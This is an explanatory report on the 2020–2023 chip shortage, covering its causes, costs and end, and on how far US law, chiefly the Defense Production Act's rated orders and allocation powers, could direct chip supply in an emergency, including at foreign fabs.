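# The US government's response to the 2020–2023 chip shortage, and what it shows about emergency control of chips

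## What was the 2020–2023 chip shortage?

Between 2020 and 2023, manufacturers around the world could not buy enough semiconductors, the chips that process, store and convert information in nearly all electronics. Carmakers suffered most visibly, halting assembly lines because they lacked parts that can cost a few cents. Makers of medical devices, telecom equipment and weapons waited far longer than usual for chips. *Semiconductors* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, dates the shortage from 2020 through 2023. *A systematic Approach to constructing a Chance-and-Risk Matrix for Semiconductor Supply Chains* (2026) cites estimates that put the lost GDP in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Yet in 2021, the worst year for carmakers, chipmakers sold more chips than in any previous year. Demand still exceeded supply, often for kinds of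 chips that few companies wanted to make.

### How chips are made, and why it takes so long

A fab is a factory that prints circuits onto thin discs of silicon called wafers. Other plants then cut the wafers into chips, which they test and package. Some companies design chips and run their own fabs. Many others only design chips and pay a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, to manufacture them. The largest foundry is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

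Engineers group chip manufacturing processes into generations, called nodes, and name them in nanometers. The number once gave the size of a transistor's gate but is now a loose label, as the Semiconductor Industry Association (2021), the US chipmakers' trade body, explained in comments to the Commerce Department. Smaller numbers mean newer processes and more transistors in the same space. In 2021 the most advanced node, known as the leading edge, was 5 nanometers, and only two companies, both foundries, could manufacture chips at that node. Phones and AI systems depend on leading-edge chips. Legacy chips, made at roughly 28 nanometers and above, handle simpler tasks, such as reading brake pressure for an antilock system. Many analog chips and sensors gain little from a smaller node, so their makers have had no reason to switch to one.

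The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Shortage Constrains Vehicle Production* (2021) sets a lower cutoff between old and new chips, at 10 nanometers. The choice of cutoff hardly matters for this shortage, because the scarcest microcontrollers, the small processors that run functions in cars and medical devices, came from nodes that are old by either definition. The Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) lists 40, 90 and 250 nanometers as examples. These older processes attract little investment. Legacy chips for cars earn thinner margins than leading-edge chips and have to meet stricter quality standards. Many come from fabs that handle only 200-millimeter wafers, for which new equipment is hard to find. Chipmakers had committed $382 billion to expansion by late 2021, but the analytics firm IHS Markit, cited by the Congressional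 Research Service, estimated that only 6 percent of it would help supply the legacy chips that carmakers need.

Production is slow even in a fab with spare capacity. A wafer goes through 400 to 1,400 steps, which take about 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes. Packaging and testing can add another six weeks, so the wait from order to delivery can reach 26 weeks, according to the trade association's *Chipmakers Are Ramping Up Production to Address Semiconductor Shortage* (Yinug, 2021). Switching manufacturers typically adds a year or more because engineers must adapt the design to the new manufacturer's process, according to the World Economic Forum's *When the chips are down* (2022).

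Building a fab takes even longer. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) gives an average of 18 to 24 months, while GAO, which counts permits, utility connections and installing equipment, gives two to five years. So for the first couple of years of a shortage, companies can raise output only by running existing fabs harder and finishing those already under construction. The industry regards 80 percent utilization as full, since machines need maintenance, but from December 2020 the monthly rate was above 95 percent. That figure comes from a trade body that was arguing at the time against government allocation of chips, so it had a motive to show its members straining. But companies' answers to a Commerce Department questionnaire also put the vast majority of fabs above 90 percent.

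### How sellers choose among buyers

Sellers normally decide which customers get scarce chips, a choice called allocation, and they follow no common rule. According to the Congressional Research Service, foundries weigh the demand for each type of chip and the profit it brings. Sellers may also consider how firmly customers commit to their orders. During the shortage, for example, the supplier Microchip began to favor customers who committed to 12 months of orders they could not cancel. Before that, buyers could cancel with 90 days' notice.

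In a shortage, prices affect who gets chips less than one might expect. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) describes a car that cannot work without one cheap chip. The carmaker's demand for that chip barely responds to its price, because an unfinished car costs it far more than an expensive chip. But explicit and implicit contracts between suppliers and customers keep prices from adjusting, so prices don't direct chips to the buyers who need them most. Suppliers instead allocate chips by place in the queue and by their own judgment of which customers matter.

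Carmakers were badly placed on both counts. They typically bought finished electronic control units (the boxes that manage an engine or an airbag) from parts suppliers, ordered them just in time, and knew little about the companies further up the supply chain. About 70 percent of the microprocessors in those units came from TSMC, but the whole car industry provided only about 3 percent of TSMC's revenue.

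### From cancelled orders to closed plants

Some causes of the shortage predated the pandemic. The Commerce Department found that equipment for making older kinds of chips was already hard to get before 2020, and electric cars and 5G networks were pushing up demand.

In the spring of 2020, carmakers expected a long slump, so they cut their production plans and cancelled chip orders (Fortune, 2021). Meanwhile, people working and studying at home were buying electronics, and China's laptop exports rose 9.8 percent in the first half of the year. Chipmakers made the ordinary commercial decision to give the capacity carmakers had released to the industries that were asking for it.

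Then car sales recovered sooner than the industry had planned for. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on an earnings call that demand for car chips fell until the third quarter of 2020 and suddenly rose in the fourth, Taiwan News reported in April 2021. By then the fabs were full. Chipmakers busy with the big smartphone companies turned away carmakers and electronics firms that had cut back early in the pandemic, according to SupplyChainBrain's *Chip Shortage Spirals Beyond Cars to Phones and Consoles* (2021). Lead times were up to half a year, so even if a foundry accepted an order in December 2020, the chips might not have reached an assembly line before June. Under pressure from carmakers and several governments, TSMC said in January 2021 that it would give car chips priority.

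A run of accidents followed:

- In February 2021 a freeze in Texas cut power and water, and NXP, Infineon and Samsung had to shut down plants in Austin.
- On March 19 a fire broke out at the Naka factory of Renesas, a Japanese company with nearly a fifth of the world market for microcontrollers. Production restarted on April 17 and regained its old level on June 24, according to Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021).
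- COVID outbreaks later closed factories in Malaysia, which packages and tests chips and handles an estimated 7 percent of world supply.
- Taiwan had its worst drought in more than half a century, and leading chipmakers there trucked in water to keep production going.

These events made the shortage longer and deeper, but they didn't start it. Carmakers were already short of chips when the Texas grid failed.

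Carmakers were closing plants even though the industry sold more than a trillion chips in 2021, a record, and sales of chips designed for cars beat their previous monthly record in every month from September 2020 through November 2021. This was partly because cars needed more chips. Goldman Sachs estimated that vehicles in 2021 used about 40 percent more semiconductor devices than those built before the pandemic. The mix of chips probably explains the rest. Total sales don't show whether each plant got the particular microcontrollers it needed, and a single missing chip can keep a car from being finished. Foundries also suspected that parts suppliers were placing duplicate orders to build up stock, although buyers who responded to the Commerce Department reported holding only days' worth of the chips they found hardest to get.

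### How the shortage eased

The shortage ended at different times for different chips, starting with those used in electronics. Sales of phones and computers slumped in 2022, and by the fourth quarter an index of chip inventories had moved into moderate surplus, according to Gartner's *Navigating the Dynamics of the Chip Market* (2023). Memory chips went from scarce to oversupplied. The head of Micron, an American memory maker, described the worst imbalance between supply and demand in 13 years, and the company's quarterly revenue fell by 47 percent. Analysts surveyed for Nikkei Asia's *Chip glut to last most of 2023 while automotive crunch persists* (2023) said that even data-center chips were in surplus at the start of 2023.

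The shortage continued for cars. Quoted delivery times for power semiconductors, which control electrical currents, lengthened from 31–51 weeks in May 2022 to 39–64 weeks in November, while phone chips were piling up. Gartner expected a surplus of analog chips, while Nikkei's analysts expected those that manage power supplies to stay tight throughout 2023. In July 2023 S&P Global Mobility, a car-industry forecaster, judged the crisis largely resolved in *The semiconductor shortage is – mostly – over for the auto industry* (2023). It found that chip supply was still constrained but predictable enough for carmakers to plan around.

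The shortage eased largely because demand for consumer electronics weakened, carmakers adapted, and some chipmakers shifted capacity toward cars. New capacity also helped in some areas, including analog chips. But S&P Global Mobility warned that nobody had fixed the underlying lack of capacity at older nodes.

### What it cost

Plant shutdowns cut North American vehicle production by 2.3 million in 2021, according to data from the consulting firm AutoForecast Solutions that the Congressional Research Service published that December. This is the figure quoted most often in Congress's own papers, but later counts are higher. GAO's *Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022) cites an industry representative's figure of 3 million. Business Insider reported that AutoForecast Solutions had raised its 2021 figure to 3.25 million and counted another 1.62 million for 2022.

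The Commerce Department used much larger numbers. In January 2022, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo wrote in *Secretary Raimondo Announces Results of Request for Information on Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2022) that carmakers had built nearly 8 million fewer cars than expected in 2021, and that "some analysts" put the lost revenue at more than $210 billion. She didn't name the analysts or the region. The losses are almost certainly worldwide, though a reader could take them for American ones because the passage is about American inflation and auto workers. AlixPartners' *Shortages related to semiconductors to cost the auto industry $210 billion* (2021), a consulting firm's forecast from the previous September, puts the global industry's losses at 7.7 million vehicles and $210 billion in revenue.

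That forecast may have been too low. S&P Global Mobility later estimated that the world lost more than 9.5 million vehicles in 2021 and 3 million in 2022, while AutoForecast Solutions put the losses at 11 million and 4.38 million. All of these figures are estimates of vehicles that companies planned to build but did not, so they depend on how realistic the plans were. Both firms' estimates show that 2021 was by far the worst year.

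Scarcity also raised US car prices, by 11.8 percent for new cars and 37.3 percent for used ones, according to GAO. Carmakers offset part of their losses by putting the chips they had into their most profitable models and cutting back on discounts, and some earned more on fewer cars. Outside the car industry, one medical device maker told GAO that its lead times had grown from 56–84 days in 2019 to more than a year in 2021. The White House reported that the shortage may have taken a percentage point off US GDP in 2021. This is the broadest and least certain of the estimates, and it came from an administration that was asking Congress for $52 billion in chip funding.

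### How Washington responded

The main steps on the American side, in order:

- January 1, 2021: Congress enacted a first CHIPS law inside the annual defense bill. It authorized subsidies for US chip plants but did not fund them.
- February 24, 2021: President Biden signed Executive Order 14017, which set off reviews of critical supply chains, chips among them.
- April 2021: the White House brought together executives from Ford, General Motors, Intel, Samsung, TSMC and others, a meeting described in OODA Loop's *Building Resilient Supply Chains and Semiconductor Manufacturing*.
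- June 8, 2021: the administration released its 100-day review and announced a task force on short-term disruptions, as set out in the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force* (2021). The Senate passed a bill to fund chip subsidies the same month.
- September 2021: officials met the industry again, an occasion that the trade association greeted in *SIA Welcomes White House Meeting on Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). The Commerce Department issued its request for information (RFI), a questionnaire to chip producers and buyers.
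- January 25, 2022: the department published the results.
- August 2022: the CHIPS Act became law, with $39 billion for semiconductor plants and equipment.
- September 2024: the department made its first award under the program, more than a year after S&P Global Mobility had judged the car industry's crisis largely over.

Subsidies on that schedule could not help a carmaker short of microcontrollers in 2021. To direct chips in an emergency, a government has to know which chips are short, who holds them and which fabs make them. It has to decide whose orders to prioritize when a carmaker, a hospital supplier and a phone company can each make a case. It also has to compel companies that would rather serve someone else, even though about three-quarters of the world's chipmaking capacity was in East Asia. The question is whether Washington could do any of this in a shortage.

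## What powers did Washington have to direct chip supply?

Most of Washington's power to direct chip supply comes from one statute, the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress passed it in September 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, and modeled it on the war powers of the 1940s. Congress let four of the Act's original seven titles lapse in 1953, ending the powers to requisition property, fix prices and wages, settle labor disputes and control consumer credit (Neenan and Nicastro 2023, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*). So in 2021 President Biden could not use the Act to seize a warehouse of microcontrollers or cap what brokers charged for them. One surviving section also forbids interpreting the rest of the Act as allowing price controls unless Congress first passes a joint resolution.

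Three titles of the Defense Production Act remain in force. Title I covers priorities and allocation, Title III covers money for production, and Title VII covers definitions, surveys and agreements between companies. All three depend on the phrase "national defense", whose meaning has broadened considerably since 1950. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *Priorities and Allocations* defines it to include energy production, space, emergency preparedness, and the protection and restoration of critical infrastructure. Chips for missiles, hospitals or the power grid easily fit this definition. Chips for new pickup trucks fit less well, though a lawyer could probably argue that they qualify, since the government counts the manufacture of transport equipment among its critical infrastructure sectors. Critics think the definition has become too broad. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*,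 an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the law a general-purpose tool of presidential economic intervention.

Presidents have delegated their Title I powers to departments by subject. According to a training presentation by the defense contractor General Dynamics Mission Systems, the Agriculture Department handles food, the Energy Department handles energy, and Health and Human Services handles health resources. The Commerce Department handles resources not assigned to another department, including chips.

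### Rated orders

Under section 101 of the Act, the president may require a company to accept an order that promotes the national defense and fill it before any other. The U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders* applies this power to "any person he finds to be capable" of performing the work. Commerce exercises the power through a regulation called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. An order under the system, called a rated order, carries a rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement, prescribed in the Code of Federal Regulations, that certifies it for national defense use.

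There are two ratings, DO and DX. DO orders go ahead of unrated orders, and DX orders go ahead of both. The Pentagon keeps DX for a short list of its most important programs. Between orders with the same rating, the earlier one goes first, according to *Summary of DPAS Requirements* (2025), a guide from the American foundry SkyWater Technology.

A supplier can refuse a rated order on few grounds, such as when it doesn't supply the item or the customer won't meet its usual price and terms. If it can't deliver by the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can, and it can't use unrated orders as an excuse. It may not charge extra, and it must put the rating on its own purchases for the job, so the priority extends down the supply chain.

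In return, section 707 of the Act protects the supplier from liability to its other customers. *Defense Production Act Lapse*, a client alert from the law firm Haynes Boone, explains that a chipmaker that delivers late to a phone company because it was filling a rated order does not owe the phone company damages. The government does not compensate the phone company either. A supplier that willfully disobeys faces a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The fine is trivial for a chipmaker, so the prison term, a possible court injunction and the loss of government business probably matter more.

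Rated orders are routine. Haynes Boone cites a GAO count of more than 2.5 million rated orders and contracts in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or over 350,000 a year. The Defense Department is the most frequent user of the Defense Production Act. A rated order for the benefit of carmakers would have been new in 2021. A carmaker cannot rate its own orders for ordinary cars. An agency must first approve a program that needs them, and an official must sign a determination that the program serves the national defense.

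### One rated order at a full US fab

Suppose an American fab starts 30,000 wafers a month, all for paying customers, and gets about 1,000 good microcontrollers from each. After a disaster, the government approves a program to restore the power grid. A company that makes control equipment for the program needs 3 million microcontrollers and sends the fab a DO-rated order for delivery in ten weeks.

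1. **Checking the product.** The fab looks at whether it makes this microcontroller. If another company's fab does, the order can stop here. The rating does nothing to shorten the year or more it takes to move a design.
2. **Answering.** The fab does make it, so it has to accept. But making and packaging the chips can take 18 weeks, so the fab offers that instead of ten. Ordinarily it has a couple of weeks or so to reply, while an emergency order can set a deadline of hours.
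3. **Rescheduling.** The order needs 3,000 wafers, a tenth of one month's starts. Wafers already on the line carry other customers' circuits, and the fab can't convert them. It has to use wafers it has not yet started. It can also let the rated wafers go first at each machine, which speeds them up a little and slows everyone else down.
4. **Choosing who waits.** If the fab spreads the burden evenly, every other customer waits about three extra days. If it puts the whole burden on a customer that normally buys 3,000 wafers a month, that customer loses a month's supply. The regulation leaves the choice to the fab, which might well protect its biggest accounts.
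5. **Passing on the rating.** The fab puts the rating on its orders for chemicals and blank wafers from American suppliers. If it packages its chips in Malaysia, however, the Malaysian plant has no duty to honor the rating, and the chips could sit in a queue there.

A typical military order is far smaller. If a maker of military radios needed 60,000 chips, the order would take 60 wafers, less than two hours of the fab's output. Defense buyers take a small share of most fabs' production, which is probably why the system causes other customers so little trouble in normal times. Rated orders on the scale of a civilian industry would be much more disruptive. Ten grid-sized orders in the same month would take all of the fab's wafer starts.

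At that point the ratings are not much help, because all ten orders outrank the unrated work and only their arrival dates rank them against each other. A late order for ventilators would wait behind an early one for something less urgent, unless Commerce changed the sequence. Unrated customers, however important, would get nothing.

### Allocation and the civilian market

Section 101 also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities", which means dividing them among uses directly. Commerce's rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Allocation Actions*, give it three kinds of order:

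- A set-aside makes a company reserve capacity for rated orders that have yet to arrive. Commerce could tell the imaginary fab to hold back 6,000 wafer starts a month.
- A directive makes a company do something or stop doing it, such as halting production of one chip to make room for another.
- An allotment caps the amount of a material that may go to a particular use.

During the Korean War, officials used allotments to divide steel, copper and aluminum. Chips are harder to allocate this way, because a ton of steel can go into a tank or a tractor, but a radio maker usually can't use a microcontroller made for a brake controller. Officials would do better to allocate wafer starts, the number of wafers a fab begins processing. They could do so under the Defense Production Act, which lets them allocate "facilities," a term that covers fab capacity. Even then, each fab can run only certain processes.

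Allocation is slow to set up. The rules permit it only when rated orders would fail to meet defense needs or would cause severe and prolonged disruption to normal economic activity. Commerce must write a plan that names the goods and their sources, gives the percentage allocated to each purpose, sets start and end dates, and estimates the effect on civilians. It may not ration at the retail level. It must spread the burden fairly among suppliers, which is hard when only one or two American fabs make the chip.

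To control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the government must also find that the material is "scarce and critical" and essential to the national defense, and that defense needs can't otherwise be met without dislocating the civilian market badly enough to cause "appreciable hardship". For chips, the Commerce Secretary would make both findings in writing and send them through two White House advisers to the president, who would have to approve them.

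Scarcity would have been easy to show in 2021, but the finding about dislocation fit less well. Congress wrote it for a case in which defense demand leaves civilian buyers short, whereas in the chip shortage civilian buyers were mostly competing with one another. Someone challenging an order to favor carmakers over phone companies could have argued that no defense requirement was at stake. But the test may be easier to meet in practice than its wording suggests. When President Trump made the findings for ventilators and protective equipment in March 2020, he described the threat to the health system in his order and then simply stated that these goods met the criteria. Courts also tend to defer to presidents on national defense. A president who wanted to control civilian chip distribution could probably have done it, but would have faced a lawsuit and opposition from much of the electronics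 industry.

### Hoarding, surveys and cooperation

The Act has weaker tools for dealing with scarcity. Under section 102, once the president designates a material as scarce, nobody may stockpile more than they reasonably need or buy it up to resell above the market price. A designation would have let officials act against speculative brokers. It would have done little about the duplicate orders that foundries suspected, because a company that orders the same chip from three suppliers has not yet accumulated anything. Buyers also reported having little stock to give up.

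Section 705 lets the government find out which companies hold which supplies. Commerce uses it for industrial-base surveys, and it can subpoena records and seek penalties against companies that don't answer. It relied on this power in 2021 when it threatened to compel answers from chip companies. Officials must generally keep business secrets confidential, which makes companies more willing to answer but limits how much the public, or a carmaker looking for spare stock, can learn. Surveys of manufacturers continue, and in November 2026 Newsroom America carried a Pentagon announcement that it and Commerce would survey about 500 manufacturing entities on what is holding back 3D printing in the defense industry.

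Section 708, by contrast, helps companies cooperate. If rival chipmakers met to decide who would supply which carmaker, they could break antitrust law. A voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises gives them a legal defense. The president, or an official acting for him, must first find that conditions may pose "a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". President Trump used those words in a memorandum to the defense secretary on June 11, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. The one real attraction of a voluntary agreement for chips is that foreign companies can join it, while rated orders bind only companies that US law can reach. But section 708 provides a defense only under American antitrust law, so a Taiwanese or Japanese company would still have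 to worry about competition law at home.

### Money for production

Title III of the Defense Production Act lets the government make loans, guarantee loans, buy goods, commit to buying them later, and install equipment in private plants. It works by adding supply, so in an emergency it can help only as fast as new capacity is built. By GAO's estimate, a fab financed with a 2021 loan would have produced its first chips between 2023 and 2026.

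DPA funding was also poorly suited to chips. Congress provided $10 billion in March 2021 but reserved it for medical supplies and equipment until the end of September 2022, and for threats to public health after that. Title III purchases and subsidies of more than $50 million for a single industrial shortfall also normally need an act of Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A modern fab costs billions of dollars, so these limits help explain why the Biden administration went to Congress for a separate chip law.

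Presidents have since used Title III for other purposes. In April 2026 President Trump declared natural gas pipelines and storage essential to the national defense. That October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money had gone to a pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The Pentagon has asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal 2027, more than twice the roughly $13.1 billion Congress had appropriated since fiscal 2020.

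### Powers outside the Act

One power of seizure survived 1953. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act lets the president place compulsory orders for goods that the armed forces need, and take over a plant that refuses them. The president could use it to get chips for missiles but not for cars. A president is unlikely to succeed in claiming a wider power alone, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that Harry Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress.

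Export controls are a more flexible tool. Commerce can require a license to send chips, chipmaking machines or design software abroad, and refuse to grant one. The old Export Administration Act of 1979 expressly allowed controls on goods in short supply at home. The 2018 law that replaced it authorizes controls mainly for national security and foreign policy reasons. Commerce's regulations still have a part on short-supply controls, but it covers goods such as western red cedar and horses shipped by sea, not chips. Officials who wanted to keep American chips at home in 2021 would probably have had to justify doing so as a security measure. A blunt export ban would also have stranded half-finished chips, because many wafers made in the United States go to Asia for packaging.

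The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block or regulate transactions in which a foreign party has an interest, once he declares a national emergency over a threat from abroad. He could use it to stop a sale to a foreign buyer or freeze a foreign company's assets, but not to order a fab to make microcontrollers.

### The same order in Taiwan

Now suppose the maker of grid equipment sends its rated order for 3 million microcontrollers to a fab in Taiwan. The manager there can put it behind every other order without being fined, because Title I binds companies under US jurisdiction and a plant in Taiwan is subject to Taiwanese law. Giving the order priority could even expose the fab to lawsuits from the customers it delayed. Section 707 probably wouldn't protect it in a Taiwanese court, because no law had required it to delay them.

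American law mainly lets Washington restrict foreign fabs. Under the Commerce Department's foreign direct product rule, some chips made abroad need a US license if American technology or equipment went into making them. The rule works because almost every advanced fab relies on American machines. In 2020 Commerce used it against Huawei, the Chinese telecom company, and TSMC stopped supplying Huawei. Washington has no equivalent rule for making a foreign fab supply a customer such as Ford, so if a ban frees up capacity, the foundry decides who gets it.

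That leaves some indirect ways to get the chips:

- **Through an American customer.** Suppose a California design company buys 10,000 wafers a month from the Taiwanese fab and sells the microcontroller in question. A rated order binds the design company. It would have to fill the grid order first, out of chips it has in stock or on order, and make its other customers wait. The fab need not agree to anything. This is probably Washington's best route, but it works only for chips that American companies already buy, and only while they keep arriving.
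- **Through a US subsidiary.** American law fully covers a foreign company's plants in the United States, such as TSMC's in Arizona. They can't help if they don't run the right process.
- **By threatening to withhold machines, parts or software.** A fab cut off from American spare parts would soon struggle. But it would then make fewer chips for everyone, including the United States, so the threat is hard to believe in a shortage.
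- **By asking.** The Pentagon has arrangements with some allied governments, whose companies can volunteer to give its orders priority. Taiwan had no such arrangement during the shortage, and Japan and South Korea signed theirs only in 2023. Still, plain diplomatic pressure probably helped to win TSMC's promise in January 2021 to put car chips first.

The Taiwanese government could order its own fabs to supply other customers or restrict their exports, and Washington could not use the Defense Production Act to counter either move.

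### A law that keeps expiring

The DPA expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress had done 53 times by 2023, sometimes late. Neenan and Nicastro note that the Act lapsed from October 1990 to August 1991, a period that included the whole Gulf War. Congress then backdated the renewal.

The Defense Production Act lapsed again on September 30, 2025. According to Haynes Boone, companies still had to fill existing rated orders, but agencies could not issue new rated contracts or add ratings to old ones; they could arguably still place new orders under rated framework contracts already in force. Four provisions don't expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), including the protection from breach claims and the voluntary agreements, but not section 101 or section 705. So during a lapse the president can still help companies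 cooperate, but loses most of the Act's power to compel them.

In November 2025 Congress revived the Defense Production Act (DPA) until January 30, 2026, and later extended it to September 30. Section 2004 of a stopgap spending law then extended it to December 11, 2026 (Congressional Record, September 1, 2026). The Senate passed that law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress had not passed a successor to the stopgap by the end of November. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that lawmakers were discussing another one lasting into February or March. A new stopgap would probably extend the DPA too, as the last one did. If Congress misses the deadline, Washington would be unable to issue new rated contracts in a mid-December chip emergency.

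Short extensions give members of Congress more time to work out changes, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points out. The main proposal is H.R. 7688, the U.S. House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), which three Republicans and two Democrats introduced. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. In June a proposed amendment to the annual defense bill contained the same limits on Title I, while the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) offered a plain extension to September 2031.

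H.R. 7688 would also extend the Act to September 2031. It would make money easier to spend by raising the cap on the DPA fund's unspent balance from $750 million to $2 billion and removing the requirement for an act of Congress above the $50 million threshold. The president could issue rated orders only where "necessary" for the national defense, and no longer where "appropriate". But the maximum fine for disobeying an order would rise to $100,000.

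The bill would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. The Congressional Research Service describes this as a condition on all of Title I, but the bill puts it in the subsection on controlling civilian distribution, so routine military orders appear to be exempt. The requirement would not be much of an obstacle in a chip crisis, since a president can declare a national emergency with a signature.

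The time limit could matter more. The government could control a material's general distribution in the civilian market for at most one year, or 18 months if the president told Congress that an extension was essential. That is long enough to get through a series of fires and storms, but probably too short to build a new fab.

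## What did the White House supply-chain reviews and task forces do?

Executive Order 14017, which President Biden signed on February 24, 2021, gave officials 100 days to report on four supply chains: chips, large batteries, critical minerals and medicines. The order's text (Federal Register, 2021) mostly lists what the reports had to cover, and it did not direct chips to any buyer. Officials had to identify single points of failure, the location of key plants, goods that came mainly from countries that were or might become unfriendly or unstable, and possible substitutes. The order also called for six reviews of whole industries within a year, and for a plan to repeat the exercise every four years.

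### The 100-day report

The Commerce Department wrote the chapter on chips and had little time to gather evidence. In March it asked for public comments in a notice, *Risks in the Semiconductor Manufacturing and Advanced Packaging Supply Chain* (2021). Companies had until April 5 to reply, according to *Commerce Department Bureau of Industry and Security Request for Comments*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. The department then analyzed the risks in each segment of the supply chain, from design and manufacturing to packaging, materials and equipment, according to *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina M. Raimondo Statement*. The full 250-page report on all four supply chains came out on June 8. It quoted the chipmakers' trade association extensively, according to Communications Daily's *'Take the Lead' on Chip Shortage* (2021).

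The main finding was that the US depended on other countries for chips. By the White House's account, the US share of world chip production had fallen from 37 percent to 12 percent over 20 years. Taiwan made 92 percent of leading-edge logic chips, the kind that do the computing in phones and data centers. The US share of the mature logic chips that were in short supply was only 6 to 9 percent, so the government could have applied rated orders directly to less than a tenth of the fab output that mattered most to carmakers.

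*Semiconductor supply chain report and recommendations* (Ramaswamy, 2021) also lists as weaknesses the scarcity of equipment for smaller wafers and the lack of packaging plants in the United States. Military and other non-commercial orders were too small to sustain investment in packaging.

Officials learned a lot from the review about where companies made chips, but less about which chips were in short supply. The Department of Commerce did not announce that it could pinpoint the nodes with the worst shortfalls until January 2022, after its questionnaire to the industry.

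On the shortage itself, the report's position was that the private sector "must take the lead". The government would help companies share information and would ask allies to keep their fabs as busy as possible. It would also promote "fair semiconductor chip allocations", though the White House did not explain in its fact sheet what would count as fair. The longer-term proposals had mixed results:

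| What the report recommended | What followed |
|---|---|
| At least $50 billion for US chip manufacturing and research | Congress funded it in the CHIPS Act of August 2022 |
| A $50 billion Supply Chain Resilience Program at Commerce | Congress left it out of the CHIPS Act; Commerce later opened a Supply Chain Center without that money |
| Better information-sharing between chipmakers and their customers | Commerce held meetings, sent out a questionnaire and set up an alert system |
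| A group to find uses for the Defense Production Act | For chips, President Biden approved support for making radiation-hardened types, used in space and near nuclear explosions |
| Export controls on critical chip technology | Commerce imposed broad controls on sales to China in October 2022 |

The rejected program would have given the Commerce Department a permanent staff to map supply chains and run stress tests, and money for grants and loans. The law firm ArentFox Schiff noted in *Biden Puts Semiconductor Supply Chains Under Microscope* that Congress had neither authorized nor funded the program as of autumn 2021.

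### Meetings with chief executives

The White House held its first chip meeting on April 12, 2021, by video. Brian Deese, who ran the National Economic Council, and Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, hosted more than a dozen chief executives. Biden spent most of his time promoting the subsidies, reading from a letter in which 65 members of Congress backed them (Leonard, Laing and Wingrove, 2021, *In call with CEOs, Biden doubles down on a $50 billion plan*).

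The companies in the meeting were competing for the same chips. Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger, said afterward that many participants had objected to "carving things up for particular industries". The White House took no public position, but it had privately assured chip industry leaders that it would not support special treatment for one industry, people familiar with the matter told Leonard and colleagues.

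Three weeks later, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a General Motors executive at a conference that she was trying to get TSMC and other Taiwanese companies to "prioritize the needs of our auto companies". She said her department pushed for this every day, Tech Newsday reported in *Commerce Dept. Presses TSMC For More Chips For Automakers* (2021). This seems to conflict with what officials had told the chip industry. Perhaps they saw a difference between ordering American companies to favor carmakers and asking a Taiwanese company to do so. It is hard to tell what the pressure achieved, because TSMC had already promised in January to put car chips first.

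A second meeting followed in May. At the third, on September 23, officials again told companies that industry had to lead, according to the White House's *Readout of Biden Administration Convening to Discuss and Address Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2021). They also announced the questionnaire and a system for detecting COVID closures at chip plants.

Sameera Fazili and Peter Harrell (2021), two White House officials, explained the reasons for the meetings in a blog post the same day. When chipmakers suspect buyers of over-ordering, they may leave even genuine orders unfilled. No single company can fix this, but a government can bring together companies that normally deal with each other only through layers of suppliers. Fazili and Harrell credited the meetings with prompting General Motors' announced plans to work more directly with chipmakers.

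The argument is reasonable, but better information couldn't add much output in 2021 because most fabs were already full. It could still help a chipmaker move wafers from an inflated order to a genuine one, or decide whether to build another fab.

### The task force and the Early Alert System

The administration announced the Supply Chain Disruptions Task Force with the 100-day report. The secretaries of commerce, transportation and agriculture led it, and it covered homebuilding, transport and food as well as chips. Its best-documented results were at the ports. Los Angeles and Long Beach proposed a fee on containers left on the docks for more than nine days, with the support of a White House envoy. The number of such containers fell by more than 70 percent between November 1, 2021, and February 7, 2022, according to the White House's *Executive Order on America's Supply Chains* (2022).

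Those docks were in California, where federal officials could bring port managers, unions and railroads together, but many of the chip plants that closed because of COVID were in Southeast Asia.

Malaysia's lockdown in 2021 shows how much foreign governments' decisions mattered. In May, Malaysia announced a nationwide lockdown for June 1–14. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2021) asked the trade minister in a letter to exempt chip plants, as in earlier lockdowns, and copied the US ambassador. Malaysia accounted for 24 percent of US chip trade and was the largest direct source of US chip imports. The Malaysian government let the plants stay open with 60 percent of their workers. Malaysia's own chip industry association had also lobbied, and it thanked the government for listening, Malaysiakini reported. The companies got much of what they wanted, but there is little evidence of how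 much American diplomats contributed.

The exemption did not keep every plant running. STMicroelectronics, a European maker of car chips, shut its packaging plant in Muar for 11 days, and Germany's Infineon put the cost of its own Malaysian shutdown in the "high double-digit" millions of euros, according to Fortune (2021). Factories allowed to open were short of staff, and critics said officials applied the rules inconsistently, the South China Morning Post reported in *Semiconductor shortage*. In August Toyota said it would suspend production at 14 plants because of infections and lockdowns at its suppliers, particularly in Southeast Asia. The average wait for a chip reached 20.2 weeks in July, the longest since Susquehanna Financial Group began tracking it in 2017, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

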